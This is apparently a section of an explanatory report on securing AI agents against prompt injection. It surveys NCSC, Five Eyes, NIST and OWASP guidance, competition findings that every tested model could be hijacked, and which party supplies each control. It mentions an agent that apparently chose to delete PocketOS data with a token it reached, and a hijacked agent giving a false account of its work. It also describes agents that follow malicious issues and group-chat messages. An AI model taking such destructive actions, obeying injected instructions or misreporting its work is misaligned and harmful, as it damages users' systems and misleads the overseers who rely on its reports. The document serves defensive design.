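David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for designing systems as if the model will be fooled. A programmer can fix a classical confused deputy by adding a check on whose behalf it acts, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and limit those tools accordingly.

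This position doesn't depend on predicting the next attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which every tested model was susceptible. Some attacks worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 behaviours tested. The paper calls for defences in the system's architecture as well as in training. GitHub designs its agentic workflows on a similar assumption. Willison and Baibhav Bista proposed a simple version, in which a model that reads text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. This would prevent the triage agent from adding labels as well as changing code.

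OpenAI and Anthropic make the main case for better models and reviewers, although neither company proposes removing the sandbox. They argue, as they do about approval prompts, that people switch off controls that interrupt them too often. The tool filter in Yin's tests kept only a quarter of the useful work, so developers would probably abandon a control like it. A better model also helps where nobody has written a rule, and *INFUSE* provides some evidence for putting effort into improving the model.

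*LivePI* found that all five tested models followed every malicious instruction posted in a group chat. OpenClaw, the agent software, gave messages from any group member the same "user" role as its owner's requests. Training a model to give users priority over tool results cannot help if the agent software presents a stranger as the user. The fix has to come from that software or from limits on what the chat can trigger.

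Chu argues for combining controls so that each covers cases the others miss, and recommends at least a safety-trained model, filters on tool output, controls on memory, logs, and human review of irreversible actions. Platform limits can make human review more practical by reducing what the reviewer has to judge. If the triage agent can only propose one comment, a reviewer can check it in a few seconds. But additional controls do not always fail independently, and each one must be configured and maintained.

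These positions differ most over whether a good application check justifies a looser platform limit. Suppose a new reviewer misses only 1% of harmful actions. Someone who wants fewer interruptions might then let the agent push code without approval, while someone who assumes the model can be fooled would still require approval. The case for requiring it is stronger on a public repository, because other people run the code and a stranger can keep trying until the reviewer misses something. The looser setting may be reasonable for a private experiment with no secrets and a recent backup.

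### What official guidance recommends

David C's article, published by the NCSC on 8 December 2025, groups its advice into awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. It mainly recommends constraining the system's actions with software that doesn't depend on a language model. Marking untrusted text can lower the chance of an attack, but the article advises caution with filters that block known phrases and with products that claim to stop prompt injection. It also recommends monitoring for failed tool and API calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

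Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, led by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC), followed with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to TinyFish, the guidance also recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A triage agent that adds labels fits this advice well because a maintainer can easily reverse a wrong label, but an agent that pushes code to widely used software does not.

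On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents. These include least privilege, disposable infrastructure, a strict network allowlist with a monitored gateway, and a way to stop the agent quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The six agencies had published their guide more than five months earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October guide the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents.

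The October guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says its practices may also apply to those who deploy them. It defines a control incident as an action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The PocketOS deletion might qualify, since the agent apparently chose to do it. A key theft caused by a stranger's issue would not, because the guide treats prompt injection as an instruction. The technical limits would help in both cases, but a team that copied only this definition into its incident plan could leave out prompt injection, one of the main threats to its agent.

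OWASP (2025), a community project on software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 people. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names several of the risks, and the cases already described provide examples:

| OWASP risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A stranger's issue redirects the triage agent |
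| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Plugin4Shell delivers code that nobody reviewed |
| Unexpected code execution | A new project's setup script fetches and runs a command |
| Memory and context poisoning | A hijacked run changes AGENTS.md |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A coding agent trusts a false fix from Sentry's AI |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An approval dialog hides the file that will change |

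TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This goes further than least privilege. Two triage agents may have the same token, but the one that waits for approval before each comment has less agency. The list reflects expert agreement on what matters, and is more useful for finding gaps in a design than for estimating how likely each attack is.

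### Who can supply each control

Some weaknesses are beyond the reach of the team that deploys the agent. The triage maintainers can choose a token with fewer permissions, but only GitHub can create one that works on a single issue. The main responsibilities divide as follows:

| Party | What it can supply |
|---|---|
| The platform's owner | Narrower tokens, checks on each request, branch protection, separate caches, delayed deletion, and records of who wrote each text |
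| The developer of the model or harness | Training against injection, correct message roles, a sandbox that fails closed, accurate approval dialogs, and verification of installed plugins |
| The team deploying the agent | The choice of model, tools and permissions, limits on who can start the agent, removal of stray credentials, review of changes, and a plan for revoking access |

The deploying team can sometimes compensate for a missing platform control, for example with a separate job that limits the agent's changes to the current issue. The team then has to maintain this job and learn the platform's field names, and it can overlook one, as happened when Yin's gate missed `recipients`. The platform's owner could make such mistakes less likely by publishing a machine-readable list of the fields that specify a recipient or target.

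The PocketOS deletion involved all three parties. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored its own backups elsewhere. Better training or a reviewer might have stopped the agent from using the token. But only Railway could change which requests its tokens allowed. Railway later extended delayed deletion, which protects customers who make the same mistake, whatever model or harness they use.

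Responsibility for logs also depends on who runs the agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, notes that the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of its own cloud accounts, repositories and identity service. The article criticises the October guide for leaving identities and API tokens out of its list of layers to monitor. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring, but this division of records matters to the triage maintainers. GitHub's records show what the agent's token changed, even if a hijacked agent gives a false account of its work. The maintainers also need the model's inputs and tool calls to learn which text caused the change, and they should arrange access before the first incident.
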